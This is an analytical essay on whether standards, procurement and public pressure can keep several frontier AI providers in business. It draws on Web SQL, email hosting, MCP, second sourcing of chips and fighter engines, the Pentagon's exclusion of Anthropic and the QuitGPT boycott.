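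Every browser maker that wanted Web SQL used SQLite, a free database program in the public domain. The draft standard required browsers to support the same SQL commands as SQLite version 3.6.19, and nobody wrote an independent definition of those commands. In November 2010, the draft's editor announced in *Web SQL Database* (Hickson, 2010) that work had stopped because the W3C needed "multiple independent implementations" and had only one.

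Some web developers were appalled. Maynard (2011) complained on a W3C mailing list that Web SQL had died because SQLite was "too good". Another participant, Aryeh Gregor, argued that the rule was only a means to ends such as competition and freedom from lock-in. He thought sharing SQLite already achieved most of these ends, since it was free for everyone and ran on every major operating system.

The browser developer Sicking (2011) replied with practical objections. SQLite's developers didn't promise that each new version would accept exactly the same commands. Browser makers had to install new versions to fix security holes, and website owners couldn't control when their visitors' browsers updated, so an update could break a site without warning. Browser makers would also have been stuck with SQLite even if a better database appeared.

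Google later ran into the first of these problems. Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL* explains that the need for security updates conflicted with the requirement to behave like SQLite 3.6.19. WebKit dropped Web SQL in 2019, and Chrome removed it in version 119. The W3C had meanwhile moved on to IndexedDB, a simpler design that browser makers could build on any database.

The two-implementation rule stopped one program, SQLite, from becoming the official definition of a web standard, but it didn't lead anyone to write a second program. A rival would have taken years to build and would have had to compete with something free. The W3C could only withhold its approval, and Chrome offered Web SQL for years anyway. A standards body could likewise refuse to endorse an AI interface that only one provider supported, but that wouldn't create another provider.

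### Why email is concentrated despite open protocols

Nottingham argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that open standards may be necessary to avoid centralisation but are not sufficient. He considers an internet function centralised when one company or a small group can exclusively observe, control or charge for it. The paper was published in the IETF series in December 2023 as his own view, not the organisation's consensus.

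An open protocol lets other companies offer the same function, but it can't make customers choose them or remove the advantages of size. Companies can also adopt a protocol without connecting to their rivals. XMPP, for instance, lets people on different chat services message each other, but many of the largest services that used it kept their users separate. Decentralising one part of a system may just move concentration to another part, such as hosting.

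Nottingham wants standards to make switching easy, which depends partly on getting their complexity right. Few organisations have the resources to implement a very complicated standard, and he gives web browsers as an example. If a standard is too simple, companies add their own extensions and customers come to depend on them.

Email's open protocols let the owner of a domain change providers without changing anyone's address. The owner of example.org, for instance, publishes a DNS record naming the server that receives the domain's mail. To change hosts, the owner edits that record and copies the old messages across. Someone with a gmail.com address can't take it to another host, because Google owns the domain.

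Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* counted the mail server (MX) records for the million most popular domains. In July 2026, Google received mail for 21.8% of the domains with such a record, Microsoft for 16.8%, and the next company for 1.9%. The share of domains running their own mail server had fallen from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4%. Nottingham's explanation is that measures against spam have made a mail server much harder to run, and that a small operator has little recourse if a large host rejects its messages.

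The two leaders' shares depend on how they are measured. UC San Diego's *Who's got your mail?* gives Google 28.5% and Microsoft 10.8% of popular domains in 2021, and both shares had grown since 2017. W3Techs (2025) puts Gmail at 16.7% of all websites but 33.2% of the thousand most popular.

Email hosting is still much less concentrated than AI. Berezin's figures imply an HHI of about 760 to 830, depending on how smaller hosts divide the remaining domains, compared with at least 4,067 for business spending on AI APIs. The email figure understates concentration, though, because it counts a domain with two mailboxes the same as one with 200,000, and counts all of gmail.com as a single domain.

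Thousands of small mail hosts survive partly because the protocol lets them exchange messages with Google and Microsoft, and partly because a mail server is cheap enough that a host can stay in business with a few hundred customers. Frontier AI costs too much for a provider to survive on so few customers, however good the standards are.

### What AI companies have standardised

The most widely copied format for sending requests to a model through its API is OpenAI's Chat Completions, which no standards body designed. Other companies imitated it so that software written for OpenAI's models would work with theirs, and both Google and Anthropic offer compatible versions. The shared format covers basic requests well, but newer features often work only in a provider's own format.

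The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to outside tools and data. A company can connect its customer database, for example, through a small program called an MCP server. The server gives any compatible AI application a list of the operations it supports, and the application sends it requests in a standard form. Connecting five AI applications to 40 tools could take 5 × 40 = 200 connectors without a shared protocol, but it takes 5 + 40 = 45 pieces of software with one.

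Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP quickly. SD Times lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that support it, and counts more than 10,000 MCP servers. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The new foundation's top-tier members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025).

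The foundation's board controls the budget and recruits members, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the technology (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, to prevent any one organisation from taking over. The maintainers at the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) came from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic would now find it hard to use the protocol against its rivals, because their engineers help run it and its open licence lets anyone copy the specification.

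The July 2026 version of MCP keeps the core small and moves some advanced functions into optional extensions, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. This makes MCP easier to implement but creates the risk Nottingham describes. If a customer relies on an extension that only one provider supports well, the shared core won't help them much when they want to switch providers.

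Concentration may also be moving to the companies that host MCP servers. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found 65 of 76 reachable servers on Cloudflare's network, which gives an HHI of about 7,360. But 56 of the 76 came from a single commercial registry, Smithery, which hosts all of its own listings. If all 56 are on Cloudflare, as their shared address suggests, only 9 of the other 20 servers are. The HHI for those 20 is about 2,750, which is still high, but the sample is tiny.

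Other standards cover agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, also now at the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different companies describe their abilities and pass tasks to one another. It is more useful for combining providers than for replacing one. OpenAI's AGENTS.md is a text file of instructions for coding agents, and rivals' agents can read it too. Campus Technology reports that 40,000 open-source projects use it.

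Routing services such as OpenRouter go further and give developers one account and one format for hundreds of models. Changing the model can be as simple as changing its name in the request. But the new model may still respond differently to the customer's instructions, and the customer now depends on the routing company too.

### Where a migration gets expensive

Suppose an insurer has built an agent that reads claims, looks up policies and drafts decisions. The agent runs on OpenAI's models, and the insurer wants to move it to Anthropic's Claude.

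1. **Approval.** The insurer's lawyers and security staff check how Anthropic stores and protects data, and negotiate a contract. Their earlier approval of OpenAI doesn't carry over.
2. **API.** Engineers point the software at the new model. This is quick if they used only the common format.
3. **Tools.** The agent reconnects to the insurer's databases. MCP servers need few changes, whereas connectors built for one provider need rewriting.
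4. **Prompts.** Staff have refined the agent's instructions by trial and error. The text is easy to copy, but a sentence that made one model careful may make another refuse ordinary claims.
5. **Fine-tuning.** The insurer had given its OpenAI model extra training on past claims. It can reuse the examples but can't take the trained model with it, so it has to repeat the training or find a substitute.
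6. **Memory.** The agent has stored notes and conversations on OpenAI's servers. Engineers export what they can and convert it for a system that stores and retrieves information differently.
7. **Agent platform.** OpenAI's platform decides which step runs next, what the agent may access and what happens after an error. Engineers rebuild those rules elsewhere.
8. **Evaluation.** The old test results don't apply to the new model. Experts have to mark its answers, and the insurer then runs both systems side by side before it trusts the new one.

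The table gives made-up but plausible costs for this migration, assuming the agent uses 12 tools.

| Step | Weeks of work without shared standards | Weeks with them |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 6 | 6 |
| API | 4 | 1 |
| Tools | 24 | 3 |
| Prompts | 8 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 |
| Memory | 6 | 6 |
| Agent platform | 10 | 10 |
| Evaluation | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 56 |

In this example, standards remove most of the work of connecting the software but only 30% of the total. At $5,000 a week, the migration costs $280,000 instead of $400,000.

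The old provider can charge more because of the switching costs that remain. If the insurer plans three years ahead, OpenAI could charge it up to about $93,000 a year more than an equally good rival before leaving became worthwhile. That premium would be 2% for a customer spending $5 million a year on models, but 47% for one spending $200,000. A small customer with a complicated system can therefore be more locked in than a large one.

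Frequent model releases reduce this disadvantage. When OpenAI replaces a model, the insurer has to check its prompts and repeat its evaluation even if it stays with OpenAI. Those two steps take 20 of the 56 weeks, so moving to Anthropic then adds only 36. But frequent releases also make a standby provider more work to maintain, because the insurer has to retest the standby's new models too.

### How locked in are customers?

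The best recent data on agent platforms comes from an August 2026 survey by VB Pulse, the research arm of the news site VentureBeat. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's platform named it as their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 (38%) using Anthropic's.

The 169 companies in the survey chose to take part, and those using both platforms appear in both groups, so the two groups aren't independent random samples. If they were, the 95% margins of error would be about 10 percentage points for OpenAI's figure and 14 for Anthropic's, and the 31-point gap would be too large to be due to chance alone. Between spring and August, the most popular platform changed from Microsoft's to Anthropic's, back to Microsoft's and then to OpenAI's. Marshall notes that the sample changed too, so the survey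 can't establish a trend.

A company can choose a main platform without being locked in, since it may simply prefer that one. Of the 169 companies, 121 named platforms they were considering adopting, adding or replacing within a year. Some do worry about dependence. When asked for their main concern about letting a model provider control their agents, 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools and 16% chose vendor lock-in. A third expected to combine a provider's platform with outside software by the end of 2026, while 26% expected to rely on a service the provider manages.

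Spending on models themselves still shifts quickly between providers. On OpenRouter, weekly spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's in September, for the first time since February 2024. But switching is easiest for OpenRouter's users, and large companies often buy through negotiated contracts or cloud marketplaces. Anthropic's rapid gains among businesses are also weaker evidence of easy switching than they look, because the market was growing so fast that a provider could gain share mainly by winning new projects.

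Lock-in could grow as companies use more agents. A chatbot that answers simple questions needs little more than a prompt and an API connection. An agent that handles claims accumulates memory, permissions and test results, which current standards cover least.

### Easier switching doesn't pay for training

Of the five conditions for keeping several suppliers, standards mainly improve interchangeability. They don't penalise a customer for joining the majority, and they bring a second provider no income unless customers choose it. They sometimes make market shares easier to see. Berezin could count email hosts because every domain publishes which host it uses, but a company's requests to an AI model leave no public record.

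Buyers could borrow the two-implementation rule by treating an important AI application as finished only once it passes the same tests on models from two providers. This would reveal hidden dependence on one provider early, when it is cheapest to fix, and give the company a tested alternative. The rule has the same limit here as it did with Web SQL. If only one model can do the job, the application fails the test, and the company has to wait or make an exception.

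Easier switching could even make it harder for several providers to survive. In the earlier example of a $100 billion market, three equal providers with fixed costs of $10 billion each made a small profit at a gross margin of 33%. If easier switching lowers prices until the margin is 25%, each earns $8.3 billion before fixed costs, and one eventually has to leave. The remaining two could then survive at the same margin, each earning $12.5 billion before fixed costs.

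But standards also help a new or struggling provider win customers from the leader. Nottingham adds that companies using a common protocol can still compete by specialising in what they build on top of it. If AI providers' models become close substitutes as well as easy to swap, though, customers will pay less and the providers will have less money to train the next generation.

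## Can procurement keep several providers in business?

Second sourcing means keeping an alternative supplier available, usually by giving it part of an order. It has lowered prices and created lasting competitors in other industries, mostly where one buyer was large enough to make it happen. Many businesses now pay more than one AI provider. But a second provider with a compute budget like OpenAI's would need about 28% of everything businesses spend on AI, and most of that would have to come from a small group of heavy spenders.

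### Computer chips and fighter engines

When IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer, released in 1981, it wanted another company to make the same chip so that a problem at Intel couldn't stop IBM's production. Intel let Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) make its designs, and the two companies signed a wider technology agreement in 1982. IBM also supported Intel directly, agreeing in December 1982 to buy 12% of the company for $250 million.

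The arrangement lasted only as long as Intel needed it. By 1985 many other companies were selling IBM-compatible computers, so Intel depended less on IBM and kept its next processor, the 386, to itself. AMD had to work out how to copy the chip and didn't sell its own version until 1991. AMD still competes with Intel, so IBM's demand did help create a lasting rival, but for more than five years most computer makers were back to one supplier.

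The US Air Force went further and paid for a different product. In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney made the only engine for the F-15 and F-16 fighters, and the Air Force was unhappy with the engine's reliability and the company's response to complaints. The Air Force funded General Electric (GE) to develop an alternative. In 1984 it split its first competitive order, buying 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt & Whitney, and it decided the split again every year after that. A company that did badly one year still had enough work to compete in the next.

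In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed Air Force records of that competition. Over the first four years, the cost of buying engines was nearly 30% below the original estimate, and total costs, including maintenance, were about 21% below. Some of that saving may only reflect an estimate that was too high.

The GAO examined the old contest because Congress was considering a second engine for the F-35. It calculated that developing one would cost another $3.6–4.5 billion, which the government would recover if competition saved about 10–12%. The Pentagon had judged a second source worth paying for in the old contest, but it doubted that competition would save that much on the F-35 and cancelled the second engine as too expensive in 2011.

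AMD at first gave IBM a second factory for the same design. A cloud company that runs a copy of someone else's model plays the same role in AI. An AI buyer that wants the protection the Air Force got from a second design must support another company that trains its own models, which costs far more.

### Why a monopolist may invite a rival

Intel had its own reason to accept AMD, which Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini explain in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988). Customers hesitate to build their products around a part that only one company makes, because that company can raise the price once they depend on it. A monopolist that can't make a binding promise about future prices may earn more by letting a competitor in.

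Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and is worth $100 to a computer maker, which must first spend $30 per computer on designing around it. A monopolist can then charge almost $100 for the chip, so the computer maker foresees a loss of about $30 and doesn't adopt it. If the monopolist licenses a rival and competition holds the price at $60, the computer maker gains 100 − 60 − 30 = $10 and goes ahead. The original chipmaker earns $20 on each chip it sells. Even with only half the orders, it averages $10 per computer, whereas it would have earned nothing as a monopolist.

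AI customers face a similar problem, since they spend a lot on prompts, tests and connections before an agent does useful work. A new provider could reassure them by supporting shared formats, which make it easier to leave. But a provider has the most reason to invite competition before customers commit. Intel stopped inviting it once it no longer needed to persuade customers, and a dominant AI provider might do the same.

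### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

The US Department of Defense has used Anthropic's Claude for military work since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In the summer of 2025 the department, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. But it had only one supplier for its most sensitive tasks, because only Anthropic's models had also become part of classified work, through a partnership with the software company Palantir (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*).

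The two sides then fell out over terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that can force companies to supply the government. Days later, on 27 February 2026, he instead announced that Anthropic was a "supply-chain risk", a label normally used for foreign adversaries, and he made the designation formal on 3 March. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

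The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. But it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An organisation with a working second source wouldn't need to keep using a company it considered a security risk.

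### Eight agreements and one exclusion

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said it had been "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Soon afterwards he promised that the Pentagon would never again rely on a single provider, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026).

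Of the eight companies with agreements, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, through its Grok models, develop models at or close to the frontier. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly contribute cloud services, Nvidia is best known for its chips, and Reflection is a start-up that works on open models. The number of frontier providers has still risen from one to three. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the change was "long overdue". She thinks staff also learn where each model is unreliable by comparing several.

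The move was slow even for a buyer with so much authority. Michael said at a technology event in Washington that he couldn't simply turn on other models because classified systems take a lot of work to connect to, Defense One reported. By June the department had completed about two thirds of its transition, with what Michael described as minimal disruption, and it had until 29 September to remove all Anthropic software, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The whole process was due to take seven months, while the June shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a contract with a second provider is little help in an emergency if connecting to it takes half a year.

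The Pentagon had made a similar decision about cloud computing a few years earlier. It first planned to give one company a contract worth up to $10 billion, but cancelled it in 2021 after long litigation and divided the work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Rand Waldron of Oracle considers that arrangement a model for buying AI. He told Nextgov/FCW that officials want to replace Anthropic "with four model providers", because the best one may change within six months. Oracle sells the cloud capacity for such arrangements and would benefit from them, but the experience with Claude supports his argument.

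The Pentagon added AI providers while trying to exclude Anthropic, one of the best. Anthropic's models led or tied for first on Epoch AI's capability index for much of the period after June, and the government kept discussing the use of Mythos for cyber defence with the company. If the Pentagon had only wanted to reduce dependence, the obvious choice would have been to add three providers and keep Anthropic.

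Signing up more suppliers was voluntary procurement, whereas telling defence contractors which supplier to avoid was compulsion. Contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, as MeriTalk reported in April. But a company that does much of its work for the Pentagon may not want to maintain two systems, so the ban could affect more business than it formally covers.

### Two courts, two answers

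Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains the difference in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). One designation rested on a section of the military code, and Anthropic challenged it in a federal court in California. The other rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the appeals court in Washington, D.C., can hear challenges to designations under that law.

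In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and blocked it permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She also overturned orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using Anthropic's products. But she didn't order anyone to buy Claude, and she wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

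The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that Michael announced on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated risk. The second designation was still in force because the Washington court had declined to suspend it in April, when it weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war.

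That court upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk in terms of acts such as sabotaging a system or manipulating it to deny its operation. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts by people with bad intentions, but the majority read "deny" as declining to allow something and held that Anthropic's motive didn't matter. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the judges thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

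On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation is blocked and the other stands, so Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon contracts.

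If the September ruling survives, any provider that enforces limits on how the military uses its models risks the same treatment. The companies that took Anthropic's place accepted "all lawful" uses. The Pentagon therefore has more suppliers than before but less choice of terms. That matters to anyone who wants several providers partly so they can act as a check on one another.

The exclusion doesn't seem to have threatened Anthropic's survival. The company told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, the same quarter the Pentagon blacklisted it. The Pentagon can choose which models soldiers use, but its AI contracts so far are too small to determine which frontier providers stay in business.

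### Do businesses keep both providers?

Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, responded to the ban on Claude by saying it didn't depend on any single AI vendor. It didn't publish how it divides its spending, so outsiders can't tell whether it has tested replacements for every use or just has accounts with several companies.

Ramp's payment data shows that 16% of its business customers paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, up from 8% a year earlier (*Anthropic's breakout month*). In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52% of the businesses that used either company used both. Given the adoption rates for April, that is about 23% of all businesses. The October rates imply at least 28.6%.

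| Month in 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay both | Both, as share of businesses paying either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | 16% | 41% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | about 23% | 52% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | at least 28.6% | at least 50% |

In January, Ramp suggested two explanations for the overlap. Businesses might want both providers for the long term, with engineers preferring one and the sales team the other. Or they might be trying Anthropic as a second vendor before choosing one provider, in which case the overlap would shrink.

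Nine months later, the overlap had grown as a share of all businesses, and at least half of the businesses paying either company were paying both. This favours the first reading, but the test is weak while so many customers are new, because businesses that began paying a second provider in the summer may not have chosen yet. Both companies were losing around 4% of their customers a month in January. If that rate continued, 39% of today's customers would leave within a year (1 − 0.96¹²).

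Some evidence also supports the second reading. Businesses that paid Anthropic but not OpenAI rose from 3.5% of the total in January to nearly 12% in April. In May Ramp reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor, although in its January analysis it had found no sign of customers leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. Both findings could be true if the switching came later or if "switched" includes companies that kept a smaller OpenAI subscription. Following the same businesses for a year or two and measuring how much each pays its second provider would give better evidence than the overlap does.

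The heaviest users seem the least likely to settle on one provider. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) looked at businesses that use model-serving platforms, which give access to hundreds of models. These were only 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI, but their median spending in June was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median business that pays for AI. They added cheaper models without dropping the expensive ones. Of these businesses, 85.8% paid OpenAI, 93.2% paid Anthropic and 96.4% paid at least one of the two, so 82.6% paid both.

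A company can pay two providers and still have no fallback. If its engineers use Claude and its sales team uses ChatGPT, each team depends on one provider, and nobody has tested whether the other model could do its work. Those two subscriptions still fund the providers' research just as well as paying for a tested backup would, and possibly better, because both teams use their model every day.

### How much another provider needs

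Suppose businesses spend S a year on AI and send a share w of it to a second provider. The provider keeps a fraction m of that revenue after paying for the computing power that serves its customers. To pay for research and training, F, it needs

m × w × S = F, which means w = F/(mS)

For OpenAI, F is about $25 billion, half of its planned $50 billion compute bill for 2026. Menlo Ventures estimates S at $177 billion. With a 50% margin, the required share is 25/(0.5 × 177), or 28%. The second provider would then have revenue of about $50 billion and would spend half of it on serving customers and half on research.

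A provider with a smaller budget would need less. The next table shows what share of all business spending on AI would cover the compute bills of one or two providers besides the leader. It compares OpenAI's planned bill, a $24 billion bill (four times what Anthropic reportedly spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026), and the bill of an imaginary low-cost competitor.

| Yearly compute bill of each | Share for a second provider | Share for a second and a third |
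|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 6% | 11% |
| $24 billion | 14% | 27% |
| $50 billion | 28% | 56% |

These shares are probably too low, because the $177 billion includes much more than payments to model developers. If only half of it went to them, every figure in the table would double, and the market couldn't support a second and third provider with budgets the size of OpenAI's. The table also leaves out salaries. But consumer subscriptions and advertising can cover some of the costs, and Google can use profits from its other businesses.

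Buyers as a group might still come out ahead. A second provider's $25 billion for research is 14% of $177 billion, so buyers would break even if competition kept their AI costs 14% lower than they would be under a monopoly. A saving of that size, which is close to what the GAO wanted from a second F-35 engine, doesn't look implausible. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that the average price of a million tokens had fallen 41% since March, after a series of price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheaper technology and a shift to smaller models explain part of that fall, so the effect of competition alone is unknown.

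### Which buyers are large enough?

A Pentagon AI contract with a ceiling of $200 million could cover at most 0.4% of a $50 billion bill. The government could afford more, since $50 billion is about 5% of a US defence budget of roughly $1 trillion, but it has announced nothing near that amount.

Ordinary businesses can't do it either. The next table uses Kharazian's October figures for median spending per employee, multiplied by twelve. The last column shows how many people a group of companies would have to employ for their entire AI budgets to total $50 billion.

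| Businesses on Ramp | AI spending per employee per year | Employees needed for $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of spenders | $122,400 | 408,000 |
| Top 10% | $9,612 | 5.2 million |
| Median business | $196 | 255 million |

To keep a second provider in business, companies that spend like the median one would need more employees in total than there are workers in the United States. Persuading thousands of such companies to add a second provider would achieve almost nothing financially. The companies that matter are the heaviest spenders, the 1% that bring in 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue. If companies in this group with a total of about 817,000 employees sent half of their AI budgets to the second provider, that would be enough to sustain it.

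A few hundred companies are easier to approach than a whole economy, but these companies are an unsteady customer base. Kharazian describes them as largely venture-funded businesses in technology, finance and technical services, whose spending tends to rise and fall together. Their spending fell by nearly 10% in August, perhaps partly because of summer holidays. If investors lost interest in start-ups, a second provider could lose many of its best customers at once.

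A few buyers are large enough to matter individually. Two coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, brought in close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*, though that figure may date from 2025. Such companies choose models for millions of users and can move a lot of money by changing a default setting. But Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has a large stake in OpenAI, and Cursor works closely with SpaceX, so neither is neutral in the competition between providers.

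### Standby contracts and guaranteed orders

A standby contract gives a buyer access to a second provider at short notice. It can be worth having even if the buyer hardly uses it, but it funds very little of the provider's research. Suppose every business kept the same second provider on standby and sent it 2% of its AI spending to keep its tests up to date. The provider would receive $3.5 billion. After the cost of serving these businesses, it would have about $1.8 billion left, or 7% of a $25 billion research budget. If businesses sent it 10% of their spending instead, it could pay for 35% of that budget.

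Reserving capacity would bring the provider more money but also raise its costs. To promise that a customer can move all its work across during an outage, the provider has to keep chips free or be able to interrupt other users. The customer would get a dependable fallback, but much of the fee would pay for those chips rather than for training the provider's next model.

A guaranteed order is closer to what the Air Force did. A large company could promise its second provider 15% of its spending for three years and let the two providers compete for the rest. The second provider could show the contract to investors and lenders and borrow against it, and it would still have a strong reason to improve because most of the spending would remain open. Investment can also provide money before sales do, as IBM's did for Intel. Amazon and Google have similarly invested in Anthropic. An investor can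 wait for revenue but expects it eventually.

Guaranteed shares can weaken price competition, even in industries where they work. The economists James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in 1989 that suppliers who know a buyer wants to divide an order can sometimes keep their prices high without a secret agreement. The buyer needs an acceptable bid from both to divide the order, so neither gains much by undercutting the other. The Air Force limited this problem by keeping the option of giving one company most of the engines. An AI buyer could do the same, but only if each provider's model could take over most of the work.

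How the promised share is measured also matters. Buyers often count tokens, and a company might truthfully say that its second provider handles 30% of them. But if that provider's model costs a tenth as much per token, its share of the money is (0.3 × 0.1)/(0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1), or about 4%. Companies tend to give routine requests to cheap models and difficult ones to the best model, so token counts can greatly overstate their support for a second provider.

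## What can public pressure and industry agreements do?

Public pressure can change an AI company's conduct within days, but it does little to keep several providers in business, because people usually boycott a company for what it has done rather than for its size. The main test so far is QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI in early 2026. OpenAI promised to amend a military contract, but its user numbers kept growing. Agreements between companies could have more effect on the number of providers. Competition law allows many such agreements, but it probably doesn't allow the most helpful kind, in which providers agree to spend less on competing with each other.

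### The QuitGPT boycott

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use. Angry users spread "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and some posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

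The most detailed measurements come from the app-analytics company Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports these day-over-day changes in the United States.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
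| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

The 295% increase means that almost four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. It doesn't measure the share of users who left, and Sensor Tower didn't publish the number of uninstalls. The fall in downloads looks larger than it was because Friday's downloads were unusually high. Sunday's were only about 6% below Thursday's (1.14 × 0.87 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94).

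Claude's downloads doubled in two days (1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07), but from a low base. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its users. These figures are estimates, and other trackers got different results, including Appfigures, which put Saturday's rise in Claude downloads at 88%.

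The campaign's organisers gave their own figure of 1.5 million participants, which is much harder to interpret. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) says it included people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or registered on the campaign's website. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* says all 1.5 million had signed a pledge to delete the app. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users at the time, so it would have lost one in 600 if all of them had left. If each had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, or 0.7% of its planned compute spending for 2026.

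### Did the shift last?

The boycott had no obvious effect on OpenAI's later user totals. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, a third more than ChatGPT had in March, although the newer figure covers all its products. Google's Gemini, which the boycott didn't target, also grew by about a third, from 750 million monthly users in early February to 1 billion in October. If QuitGPT had done OpenAI serious lasting harm, OpenAI should have grown more slowly than Google. But these totals are worldwide, so they could hide a lasting loss among Americans.

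Ramp's payment data covers U.S. businesses but not consumers. The share of businesses paying OpenAI dipped between January and April but was well above its January level by October. The boycott may have contributed to the dip. Anthropic's share kept growing long after the boycott had faded from the news, so most of its rise probably has other causes.

Claude's surge among consumers has other possible explanations. Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude rose from 42nd on Apple's App Store before those ads to the top ten afterwards, weeks before the Pentagon deal. But Sensor Tower's rankings suggest a later jump, with Claude climbing more than 20 places to first in the last week of February. Anthropic had also recently let users import memories into Claude, which made switching easier. The first big rise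 in downloads came on the Friday, when most of the news was about Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI had barely announced its deal, so some of the new users were probably rewarding Anthropic more than punishing OpenAI.

Ordinary competition had already changed the consumer market far more than the boycott did. The analytics company Apptopia estimates that in the year to January 2026, ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3%, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2% (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*). The three apps' combined contribution to the HHI concentration index fell from about 4,990 points to 2,920. Google's new models and a popular image generator seem to explain much of the shift.

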